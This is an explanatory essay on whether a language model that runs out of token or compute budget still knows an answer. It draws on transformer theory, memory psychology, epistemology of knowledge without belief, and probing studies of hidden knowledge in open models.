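# Whether a model that fails to output an answer under compute limits still knows it

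## What does it mean for a model to know an answer it cannot produce in time?

Nearly every test of a large language model limits how much the model may write, how long it may run or how much it may cost. Sometimes the model reaches the limit before it has given an answer, and the resulting blank can have several causes. The model may lack the answer. It may hold the answer in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behavior) but need more working to produce it. It may have only a method, with the calculation still to do. Or it may be partway through an answer that is too long for the space allowed. Whether the model "knew" the answer depends a good deal on the cause, but the blank looks the same in each case.

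### Tokens, forward passes and thinking

A model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of one. To produce a single token it runs its whole network once. The text so far goes in at the bottom, passes through a fixed stack of layers, and out of the top comes a probability for every token that could follow. This run is a forward pass. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the loop as a recursion. If x is the question and f the function from a text to its next token, then

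f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot means "followed by" and k counts the tokens generated so far.

A model with 60 layers uses all 60 to produce its next token, whether the question is the capital of France or the product of two twenty-digit numbers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer, which limits how many sequential steps the model can do in one pass. Tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps can take many such steps. Merrill and Sabharwal draw on earlier proofs that transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) cannot handle all tasks of this kind if they answer immediately. No choice of parameters helps once the list is long enough, assuming some standard conjectures in complexity theory hold.

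A model can get around this by writing down intermediate results. If it first writes "after swap 1 the ball is under cup 4", those words become input to the next pass, which can start from cup 4. The tokens a model generates before its final answer are called its thinking, or chain of thought. Some models do this because they are prompted to, others because developers trained them to. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) estimates that in a model with L layers, each extra token allows L more steps on top of the saved work, so a task D steps deep needs about D/L extra tokens, or ten for 600 steps and 60 layers. This estimate is for dense vectors that stand in for words. An ordinary word carries much less information from one pass to the next, so a model that thinks in words should need more tokens.

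Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how much power the extra steps add. If the number of thinking tokens grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve the cup problem. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) has a related theorem and reports large gains in accuracy on tasks such as composing permutations, which is the mathematical form of the cup problem. These theorems describe what some setting of the parameters could do as questions get longer, but they do not guarantee that a particular trained model has that setting.

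Experiments mostly agree with the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 result in which a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to answer without intermediate steps. In the paper's own tests, thinking helped on tasks that need many steps in sequence but not on tasks that a single pass can manage. Simple facts are an exception, since thinking helps there too, even though they involve no obvious chain of steps.

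### The limits a run can meet

A budget is any limit on a run, and the simplest is a cap on output tokens. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, explains that the company's cap covers both the thinking and the answer, and that thinking alone may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A run that hits the cap comes back marked "incomplete", sometimes before the model has written any visible text, and the customer still pays for the thinking. A separate effort setting, which ranges from "none" to "xhigh" on some models, influences how much the model thinks without setting an exact number of tokens.

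Testers also set their own limits. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that limits in published tests are set in output tokens, turns or clock time. Typical totals ranged from 16,000 tokens for a set of medical conversations to 64,000 for a general exam of expert questions and 1 million for research-level mathematics. In their own runs, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens and up to 999 submissions per run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test built from open mathematical problems, allows a model one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A truncated run is one that any of these limits stops before the model gives a final answer.

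Allowing a model more attempts is different from allowing it a longer answer. The benefit of more attempts is usually measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a one in ten chance of answering a particular question correctly and the samples are independent, ten samples all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so pass@10 is about 0.65 while pass@1 is 0.10. An average pass@1 of 0.10 over a whole test doesn't imply the same improvement, because a model that always solves one question in ten and never solves the others has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 0.10. A high pass@k also doesn't show that the model can identify the correct answer among its samples, since a program that guesses at random among four options has a pass@10 of about 0.94.

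Many short attempts cannot always replace a long one. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes between spending a budget on one long run, where the model can build on earlier work and fix mistakes, and splitting the same budget across several independent tries. If a correct answer needs 100,000 tokens, a model limited to 50,000 tokens per try will not complete it in any of a thousand tries.

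### Four answers out of reach

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ask models which well-known band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis. Suppose a model gets this wrong when it answers immediately but right after a few hundred tokens of thinking. To test whether the fact was already stored in the model's parameters, Calderon and colleagues turn thinking off and give the model the original passage up to the point where the answer should appear. They count the fact as "encoded" if the model supplies the answer more than half the time. If the model passes this test, it holds the whole answer, has almost nothing to compute beyond finding it, and needs to write only one word.

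A model can have a method for solving a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi without having the full list of moves. In this puzzle, a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, has to go from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, with no disk ever on top of a smaller one. The method is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, then move the rest on top of it, treating each smaller stack the same way. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves and 15 disks take 32,767. Each move is easy to work out, but even at five tokens a move, the full list takes more than 160,000 tokens. Researchers disagree about what a model's failure to write it out proves.

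**The product of two long numbers.** Take two numbers of twenty digits each. There are around 10³⁹ such pairs, so no training text could contain more than a sliver of the answers. What a model can hold is the times table and the school method. That method calls for 400 single-digit multiplications and a lot of carrying, and at the end there are at most 40 digits to write. Compared with the Hanoi list the proportions are reversed, with a long calculation behind a short answer. (Multiplication is not serial by nature. A shallow circuit of the right design can do it in a few layers. But the method that textbooks teach goes digit by digit.)

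A model cannot have stored a proof that nobody has found. Epoch AI's test has 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. By 29 October, people or AI systems had settled 17 of them. For the rest, a model may have stored definitions, theorems and proof techniques, but nobody knows how much computation a proof would take, how long it would be or, in some cases, whether the conjecture is true. One problem is to find how many colours the plane needs if no two points at distance one may share a colour. The test includes it as three rival conjectures, at most one of which can be true. Examples like these go out of date quickly. The Riemann hypothesis was the obvious example until a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof on 20 November 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported the news while specialists were still checking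 the code behind the proof.

These cases require different kinds of work. *Recall* is producing an encoded fact in reply to a question, and the Oasis question requires only recall. *Derivation* is working out an answer the model does not hold from information it does hold, as with the product. *Execution* is carrying out a known method step by step without error. The product requires some execution, and the Hanoi list requires almost nothing else. A model that got each move right 9,999 times in 10,000 would finish the list without error only about 4% of the time. *Discovery* is finding an answer that no known method is sure to reach. Nobody can work out beforehand roughly how large a budget discovery needs, as they can for a known method, so a run that stopped at $300 may have been an hour from a proof or nowhere near one.

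Whether an answer is recalled or derived depends on both the model and the question. A child with a pencil has to work out twelve times twelve, while most adults recall it. Epoch AI warns that a published proof may enter the training data of later models, so a model trained the following year could recall a proof that had to be discovered in August.

### Competence, performance and know-how

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished linguistic competence from performance. Competence is a speaker's "idealized knowledge of a language's grammar", as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) puts it, and performance is the constrained use of that knowledge in actual speech. Someone who loses the thread of a long sentence still knows English. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts the distinction to machines. It defines performance as how closely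 a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes an exam by cheating or knows the material but panics and fails.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that too little computation is one of the things that can hide competence, just as a person may fail to do in their head a sum they could do at once on paper. Their example is an experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated loops, without writing out its thinking. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, where the writer "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few loops the model preferred "jars", but after more it correctly preferred "glow sticks". Only the running time had changed. Millière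 and Rathkopf conclude that failure on a small thinking budget is not reliable evidence that a model lacks the competence. The argument has force, but it does not show that every failure hides competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single test can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out.

The definition's weak spot is the phrase "under ideal conditions", which sets no limit on time or resources. A simple program could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one. Given unlimited time, it would print a proof of any statement that has one, so on a literal reading it is competent at all of mathematics. Yet few people would say it knows the proofs. Pen and paper seem a fair allowance, unlike the lifetime of the universe, and a truncated run falls somewhere in between.

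Philosophers also distinguish between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something, a distinction usually credited to Gilbert Ryle in the 1940s. Knowing that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk is an example of the first. Long multiplication is an example of the second, and a person can fully know how to do it without ever having seen a given product. Competence is closest to know-how. So when someone says that a model "knows the answer" to a multiplication it never finished, they may have good evidence that it knows how to multiply, but be making a claim about a particular number.

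### What a blank does to a safety test

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 1,319 school maths problems and changed only the output cap. With 8 tokens the model scored 0.08%, and every run hit the cap. With 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%, and only 0.2% of runs hit the cap. A tester who had only the 8-token runs would estimate the model's ability at about zero if they took running out of tokens to mean that the model can't solve the problem, and at 100% if they took it to mean that the model knows the answer. The 100% estimate is too high, since the model still failed almost 7% of the problems when it had room to finish. It is close only because the problems are easy, and the same assumption applied to the Erdős problems would credit models with proofs that do not exist.

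Safety testers face the same choice with more at stake, because developers and governments use their results to judge whether a model could, say, break into a computer network. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tried could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 5 million and recorded "cannot" would have cleared models that could complete the attack with a larger budget. Recording "can" for every run that hit the cap would have flagged the weakest models along with the strongest, so the people deciding on safeguards couldn't have told them apart.

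## Does a person who cannot recall an answer in time still know it?

Philosophers and psychologists both worked on versions of this question in the mid-1960s. The philosophers argued about an imaginary history quiz, and the psychologists read people lists of words and counted how many they recalled.

### Radford's examinee

The quiz comes from "Knowledge—By Examples", a 1966 paper by the philosopher Colin Radford. Ambardekar retells the story in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. A French Canadian named Jean insists he knows nothing about English history, but Tom quizzes him anyway. Jean hesitates, needs prompting and is fairly sure his answers are wrong, but he gets five out of ten right, including the year Queen Elizabeth I died (1603). When Tom tells him so, Jean says he might have picked it up "on a Shakespeare course or somewhere".

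Radford was attacking the view, held by most philosophers, that knowledge requires belief. On the standard analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it and she has justification for believing it. Jean doesn't seem to believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, since he thinks he is guessing and expects to be wrong. Radford held that Jean still knows it, because he remembers it. *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer, 2012) quotes a later paper where Radford explains that Jean remembers if he gives the right answers because he once learned them, and not by a fluke.

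Even if Jean was guessing, he was probably drawing on something he had once learned. If all ten questions asked for a year, someone who knew only the right century would get five or more right by chance about once in 40 million quizzes. Tom's prompts may have narrowed the choice, but they would have had to nearly give the answers away to explain Jean's score.

The objection that a faint memory falls short of knowledge is harder to answer. Jean's five wrong answers presumably felt much like his right ones, and anyone who relied on him would have gone wrong half the time. Ambardekar adds a dilemma about Jean's doubts. If Jean has a good reason to doubt his answer, that reason undercuts any evidence he has. If he has no good reason, he is being irrational, and perhaps his thinking is too disordered to credit him with knowledge. The second half of the dilemma is weaker, since nervous people often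 doubt things they know.

The philosopher David Armstrong replied that Jean's case was too unclear to test a theory with. Radford answered that "perhaps it is a clear case", and the debate made little progress for decades.

### Kate and the one-minute warning

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tried to settle the disagreement by presenting stories like Jean's to passers-by on a university campus. In their version, a student named Kate has studied hard for an exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours before it. She is relieved to reach the question about that date and waits for the answer to come to her. Then the teacher announces that the class has one more minute. Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She decides that she will have to guess and writes 1603.

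Of thirty people who read the story, 87% said Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603. In another group of thirty, asked instead whether she believed it, only 37% said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested four more stories, including one about a driver who has read that a bridge is closed and absent-mindedly drives towards it. Across all five stories, 77% of answers to the knowledge question were yes, compared with 41% of answers to the belief question.

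To test whether people refused to say "believes" only because "knows" was the better word, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wrote a version in which Kate puts down 1613, which she could not know because it is wrong. Only 27% said she believed it. The choice of verb did matter, though. When asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% of people said yes, perhaps because some took "thought" to mean "guessed". A second researcher who repeated the survey got 50%.

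Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the gap between knowing and believing with Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air and still drop them on most tries. Similarly, Kate has the capacity to produce the date, even if for a minute or so she has little tendency to rely on it. They add the condition that she must have written 1603 because of what she learned earlier.

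Rose and Schaffer think Kate believes it too. They distinguish a thought that someone consciously endorses from information that is available to her mind, which they call dispositional belief. Most adults believe that 7 + 5 = 12 in this second sense even while asleep. On their account, Kate's panic keeps her from using the information but doesn't remove it, just as packing keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the surveys to bring out this sense of belief, the results reversed. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) continues the dispute with four further studies and argues that philosophers should stop treating "knowledge requires belief" as the default.

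This dispute matters less than it might seem for someone who runs out of time, because both camps hold that Kate knows. The surveys are small and measure only how people use the word "know", but Radford and his critics were arguing about that usage.

Kate's story is easy in one respect, because she writes down the right year. If she had left the space blank, whatever memory she had would be just as intact, but her teacher would have no sign of it. To find out whether a person who left a blank has the memory, someone has to go back and try to elicit it.

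### Available and accessible memories

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested word recall in 948 high-school pupils in the Toronto area and analysed the records of 929. The pupils heard a taped list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. The words came in groups of one, two or four, each preceded by its category, as in "weapons—bomb, cannon". The pupils had to remember the words but not the categories. Afterwards, half of each class got a sheet of blank numbered lines, and the other half got a sheet listing the categories. Both halves had the same time to write, up to four minutes for the longest lists.

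People recalled more words on every one of the nine lists when given the categories, although the difference for one list was too small to be statistically reliable. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words in 48 categories, where people recalled roughly 35 words with the cues and 16 without, an increase of 19.8 words, or 126%.

The two halves of each class had heard the same tape and learned which sheet they would get only when the test began, so they must have stored about the same amount. The pupils with blank sheets therefore had many words in memory that they could not recall. Tulving and Pearlstone call a memory *available* if it is stored and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the test conditions. They conclude that nobody can infer what is available from what is accessible.

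A category name can also help someone guess. A pupil who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the size of this effect from norms for how often people name each word when given its category. On the 24-word list in groups of four, which showed the smallest reliable gap, pupils with cues wrote an average of 3.1 more words than pupils without, counting wrong words. Guessing should have added about 0.16 correct words, but the actual gain was 1.7, more than ten times as much.

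The cues helped pupils recall groups of words rather than single words. On lists with two or four words per category, pupils who remembered anything from a category remembered an average of 2.32 words from it, with or without cues. Pupils without cues missed more categories entirely. A pupil who could not recall "cow" probably could not recall "rat" either, and the phrase "four-footed animals" could help the pupil recall both.

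All the pupils then took a second test, this time with the categories in front of them. On every list but one, those who had started with blank sheets now wrote down words they had missed a few minutes before. A second try alone probably doesn't explain this, because the pupils who had cues both times averaged 21.17 words on the first test and 21.20 on the second. But the pupils who began without cues did not fully catch up with the others on any of the nine lists. Tulving and Pearlstone put little weight on the second test, because the first one may have changed what the pupils had in memory.

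Even with cues, pupils missed about a quarter of the longest list. They may have forgotten those words permanently, or a stronger cue might have brought some of them back, and the experiment doesn't show which. In general, a cue that works is good evidence that a memory was there, but we can't conclude from a failed cue that it was gone.

Access to a memory also changes without a cue. Koriat (2000) describes a later experiment in which Tulving had people study a list of words and then tested them three times in a row. Only about half of the words came up on all three tests, so a single test would have been a poor measure of what they could recall.

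### The word on the tip of the tongue

In the experiments so far, outsiders had to work out what was in someone's memory, but people often have their own view of what they know. They can't produce a name but feel certain that they know it, and sometimes they can describe it.

In *The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill (1966) read people definitions of rare words and asked for the word, which produced several hundred tip-of-the-tongue states. Before the word came, people in this state knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and which one carried the main stress. Someone trying to recall "sextant" might know that it has two syllables and begins with an s. The closer people were to finding the word, the more accurate these details were. That is hard to explain unless the word, or much of it, was already in memory.

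People have tip-of-the-tongue experiences about once a week, and more often as they get older, according to Alan Brown's *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (1991). About half the time, the word comes while the feeling lasts. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025) defines the state as a feeling that one can or will remember something, so a person can be in it even when the word isn't in memory.

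*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. When people could not recall an item, Hart asked them to predict whether they would recognize it, and then tested them. Their predictions were fairly accurate, and Hart took this "feeling of knowing" as a usable sign that the memory was in storage. Recognition is easier than recall, however, because the person sees the answer and only has to pick it out. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) note that most studies had relied on recognition tests, while a few had given people the first letter of the answer and asked them to produce the rest.

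Koriat (1993) argues that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind when people search for an answer, and how easily, rather than on a glimpse of the memory itself. What comes to mind may be fragments, such as a letter or a related name, and even wrong ones can strengthen the feeling. The feeling is as accurate as it is because most of what comes to mind about a thing one has learned is correct. But a baseball fan may feel sure that she knows a player's name because she knows so much about baseball. What a person feels she knows can therefore differ from what she knows, as Koriat (1995) discusses.

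Koriat's account weakens an argument that Jean and Kate do not know the answers. Both feel that they are guessing, but on his account this suggests only that little came to mind in the time they had. It would suggest that they had nothing stored if the feeling of knowing were a direct reading of memory.

### Can a deadline take knowledge away?

So Kate's memory of the date probably survives her panic. But she might still not know the date during that last minute, if knowledge requires more than an intact memory and the deadline affects whatever else it requires.

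Epistemologists have traditionally held that knowledge doesn't depend on anyone's practical concerns, a view Kim (2017) calls "purist" in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*. The opposing view, pragmatic encroachment, is that whether someone knows a thing depends on her practical situation as well as on how good her grounds are (Fantl and McGrath, *Pragmatic encroachment*). The usual examples involve high stakes. A memory that the bank opens on Saturdays may be good enough for knowledge if a mistake would mean a short walk, but perhaps not if it would mean losing your house.

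Shin (2014), in *Time Constraints and Pragmatic Encroachment on Knowledge*, claims that in some cases, the less time you have, the more you know. His evidence is experimental, as it was in his master's thesis, *Knowledge, Time Constraints, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2013). People are sometimes readier to say that a person knows something when she has less time, even though how much time she has makes no difference to whether it is true. Shin argues that if the ordinary use of "know" is a guide to knowledge, this is some evidence that practical circumstances affect what a person knows.

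Suppose two travellers glanced at a timetable yesterday and remember that the train leaves at 9:10. One has to run for the platform now, while the other has an hour to spare and is standing next to the timetable. It sounds fairly natural to say that the first knows when the train leaves and that the second should check, even though their memories are equally good and the spare hour doesn't change when the train leaves.

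In *Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemically Responsible Action*, Boyd (2016) doubts that such judgments are about what knowing requires, though he discusses stakes rather than time. Surveys on high stakes only sometimes find what pragmatic encroachment predicts, and Boyd argues that even those findings can be interpreted better without supposing that knowing has become harder. The same goes for the travellers. The one with an hour to spare ought to check because checking is easy, but this is advice about what to do, and it holds whether or not she already knows.

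Boyd's reading seems more plausible, but Kate's case doesn't depend on it. Even if Shin is right, his argument doesn't support the idea that a deadline removes knowledge. If anything, on his view a shorter deadline would make it easier for Kate to count as knowing. His cases are also about whether someone's grounds are good enough, whereas Kate had excellent grounds but had trouble accessing them.

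A better argument that the warning took away Kate's knowledge draws on Ambardekar's dilemma. Kate tells herself that she can't perform well under this kind of pressure. If that is true, she has a good reason to distrust whatever comes into her head during the last minute, and a good reason for doubt can undercut knowledge. But this is only a reason to distrust a panicked guess, and it has no bearing on whether what she learned from her books was right.

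Rose and Schaffer find it natural to imagine that Kate calms down and recalls the date later that day. If the deadline had removed her knowledge, she would have known the date in the morning, stopped knowing it for a minute or so and known it again by the afternoon, without learning anything in between. It is simpler to say that she knew it all along but briefly couldn't use it. She might still lose the mark, but how to score a blank answer is a separate question.

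In all these cases, the person learned the answer before anyone asked for it, and a modest cue or a short wait was enough to bring it back, or would have been. A modest cue can't supply the answer. If Tom had asked, "It was 1603, wasn't it?", Jean's agreement would prove very little. One way to check a cue is to ask how much it would help someone who had never learned the answer, which is roughly what Tulving and Pearlstone did with their norms. Similarly, the wait doesn't count if Kate looks up the date over lunch. Ambardekar's examinee, Saraswati, falls outside this group. She never read the year of Elizabeth's death, and with a minute left she works it out from remarks about the explorer Samuel de Champlain in two textbooks. If she had been too slow, she would have had no memory of the date to recall that afternoon.

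## Can a model hold a fact that it never says?

If Kate had left the space blank, her teacher could only have tried to get the date by asking her again. With an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also record the network's internal states (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) while it reads a question, and look for the answer there. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hidden knowledge" for whatever such a search finds beyond what the model's output probabilities show.

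### Knowledge as a ranking

One answer is a thin basis for deciding what a model knows, since a small change in the question's wording, or a different draw of the first token, can change it. Gekhman and colleagues instead collect many plausible answers to a question, some right and some wrong, and use information from the model to give each one a score. They then pair every right answer with every wrong one. The degree to which the model knows the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

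K = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

Ω is the set of pairs, a and ã are the right and wrong answers in a pair, and S(q, a) is the score of a as an answer to question q. The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as 0. If a question has several wordings, K is the average over them. Random scores would give a K of about one half. By this definition, a model fully knows a fact when K = 1.

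K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The simplest is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. A second corrects this for length. For a third, researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability that the model assigns to "correct". An internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state after the question and a proposed answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K is higher with an internal score than with any external one, by more than chance would explain.

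Gekhman and colleagues give a real example from Google's Gemma 2 9B. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, and its maker is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The candidates and their scores were:

| Answer | Right? | Output probability | Score when asked "is it correct?" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
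| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By output probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. With the correction for length, K is 2/8. When the model judges proposed answers, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" for the highest score, and K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

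A perfect ranking on a single question can be weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, so a yes-or-no test with a 50% cutoff would have rejected every answer in the table. A random ordering of the six answers would also put both right ones on top one time in fifteen. The case for hidden knowledge therefore depends on averages over many questions.

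### A thousand samples

The full study covers Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Each model got about 1,700 questions about who married a person, who made a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. These questions are hard to guess and have a single right answer. For each one, Gekhman and colleagues generated one answer by always picking the most probable token and 1,000 more by sampling from the model's probabilities. A larger model from a different family graded the answers. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, and the researchers added it by hand so that it could be scored and ranked with the others.

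Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model could answer nearly all of them. A probe trained on questions the model can't answer might only learn to detect when the model can't answer, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. The researchers also removed training questions that overlapped with the test facts, though some of what a trained probe finds might still come from the probe rather than the model.

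The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Among the external scores, asking the model to judge an answer always worked best, and in Llama it came fairly close to the probe. Llama can confirm many correct answers that it fails to give when asked the question.

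For 56% of questions, all 1,000 of the model's samples were wrong. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. This share falls to 7.2% if we count only questions where no sample gave a right answer in any wording and the model assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%.

If p is the chance that one sample is right, the chance of 1,000 misses in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003, so zero hits in 1,000 samples puts p below roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence. But p could be anywhere under that. At 0.3%, a right answer would turn up about once in 330 tries, so a few thousand samples would probably include one, while at one in a million, no realistic number of samples would be enough. Some of these questions may also have had a p slightly above 0.3% and an unlucky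 run, since the researchers chose them for having no hits.

The practical gain from hidden knowledge was modest. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the list of samples would have raised it to 32.0%. The gain from this addition was 11.9 percentage points for Mistral and 9.1 for Llama, but only 3.9 for Gemma, the model with the widest gap in K. So a large average gap does not mean that a model holds many complete answers that it doesn't output. Gemma's probe mostly improved the order of the list without moving the right answer to the top.

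Strict grading can also make it look as if a model hasn't stated a fact when it has. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions and then asked it general-knowledge questions. The share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, although the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. Chen and colleagues examined 300 answers that had gone from right to wrong and attributed 77.3% to wordiness or the wrong format. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of them. *Inside-Out* mostly avoids this problem because its judge accepts other wordings. Exact matching would have recognized only 19% to 40% of the right answers, depending on the kind of question, and would have made far more knowledge look hidden.

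### A verdict lost at the last step

Even when the marking is fair, a model's answer can omit information that its output probabilities still contain. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 1,200 problems that each asked whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The conclusion followed in half of them. In the rest, it differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, such as an extra "not". The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%.

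A probe on the model's internal states did far better, with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance. AUC is similar to K, but it compares answers across questions, while K compares answers to the same question.

Villuri and colleagues then looked for the point where the model loses this information. Just before it answers, the model has a score for YES and a score for NO, and it gives the answer with the higher score. The margin, which is the YES score minus the NO score, can be read without a probe, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. But every margin was above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, so the model always answered YES.

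Moving the cutoff from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81%. Villuri and colleagues chose this single cutoff using different argument structures from those they tested it on. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly by lowering the margins until they centred on zero. Letting the model think for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, about as high as the probe's 89.8%.

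The probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. For the largest model, 113 of 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Across five models, each tested with 18 versions of the prompt, accuracy very closely followed the average margin's distance from zero, while the ranking of conclusions changed much less.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for why a model's answers are no better than chance. If the margin still ranks the answers well, the cutoff is in the wrong place. If only the probe ranks them well, the model computes an answer that its outputs don't reflect. If neither does, the model has no answer that a probe of this kind can find. They checked the last case with a puzzle about an ant that walks around a grid. On long walks, the 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every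 time, and both the margin (0.54) and the probe (0.58) were close to chance. On short walks, the probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, but this is too strong as a reading of *Inside-Out*. A misplaced cutoff is equivalent to adding the same amount to every score, which does not change K because K depends only on their order. Gekhman and colleagues' best external score is also a form of the margin, computed between two letters that stand for "correct" and "incorrect", so their 40% is what remains after this correction. The two studies also test different things, since the logic task gives the model the premises, whereas the model has to recall the name of B58's manufacturer from its parameters.

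The letters may be a weak point. When Villuri and colleagues used letters in place of YES and NO, one arrangement made the 4-billion-parameter model rank the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, with an AUC of 0.03. *Inside-Out* had no such reversal, and its letter score beat the other external scores, but a plainer question might have raised the external score and narrowed the gap with the internal one. The definition requires the best of all possible external scores, and the study compares only three.

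The same doubt applies more strongly to multiple-choice tests. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to find the right option and another to predict which option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model. But they judged the model by the option it finally chose, so a bias towards one letter could explain part of the difference, and an adjusted cutoff might remove that part.

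### Recognizing an answer and producing one

The ranking test supplies the right answer, so the probe only has to score it highest. A student who picks "Volvo Buses" from a list may not have been able to name the company without the list, and most people would hesitate to say she knew the answer beforehand.

The wrong answers make this a demanding test. They come from the model's own samples, so they include the ones it is most likely to give, like "BMW" in the example. There are also usually far more than six. For the questions about spouses, the published counts imply an average of more than 200 different candidates per question, and luck would rarely put one particular name ahead of all the others. The probe ranks the correct answer first in 9% of questions, so it must be detecting something that connects the question with its answer.

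Choosing one name out of 200 takes about 8 bits of information, and choosing one out of the world's 8.2 billion people takes about 33. A right answer that scores higher than the model's most common mistakes might well score higher than every other person's name too, but the study could not score everyone. If it does, a program could find the answer by running the probe on a list of every living person, though that would not mean the model could answer the question.

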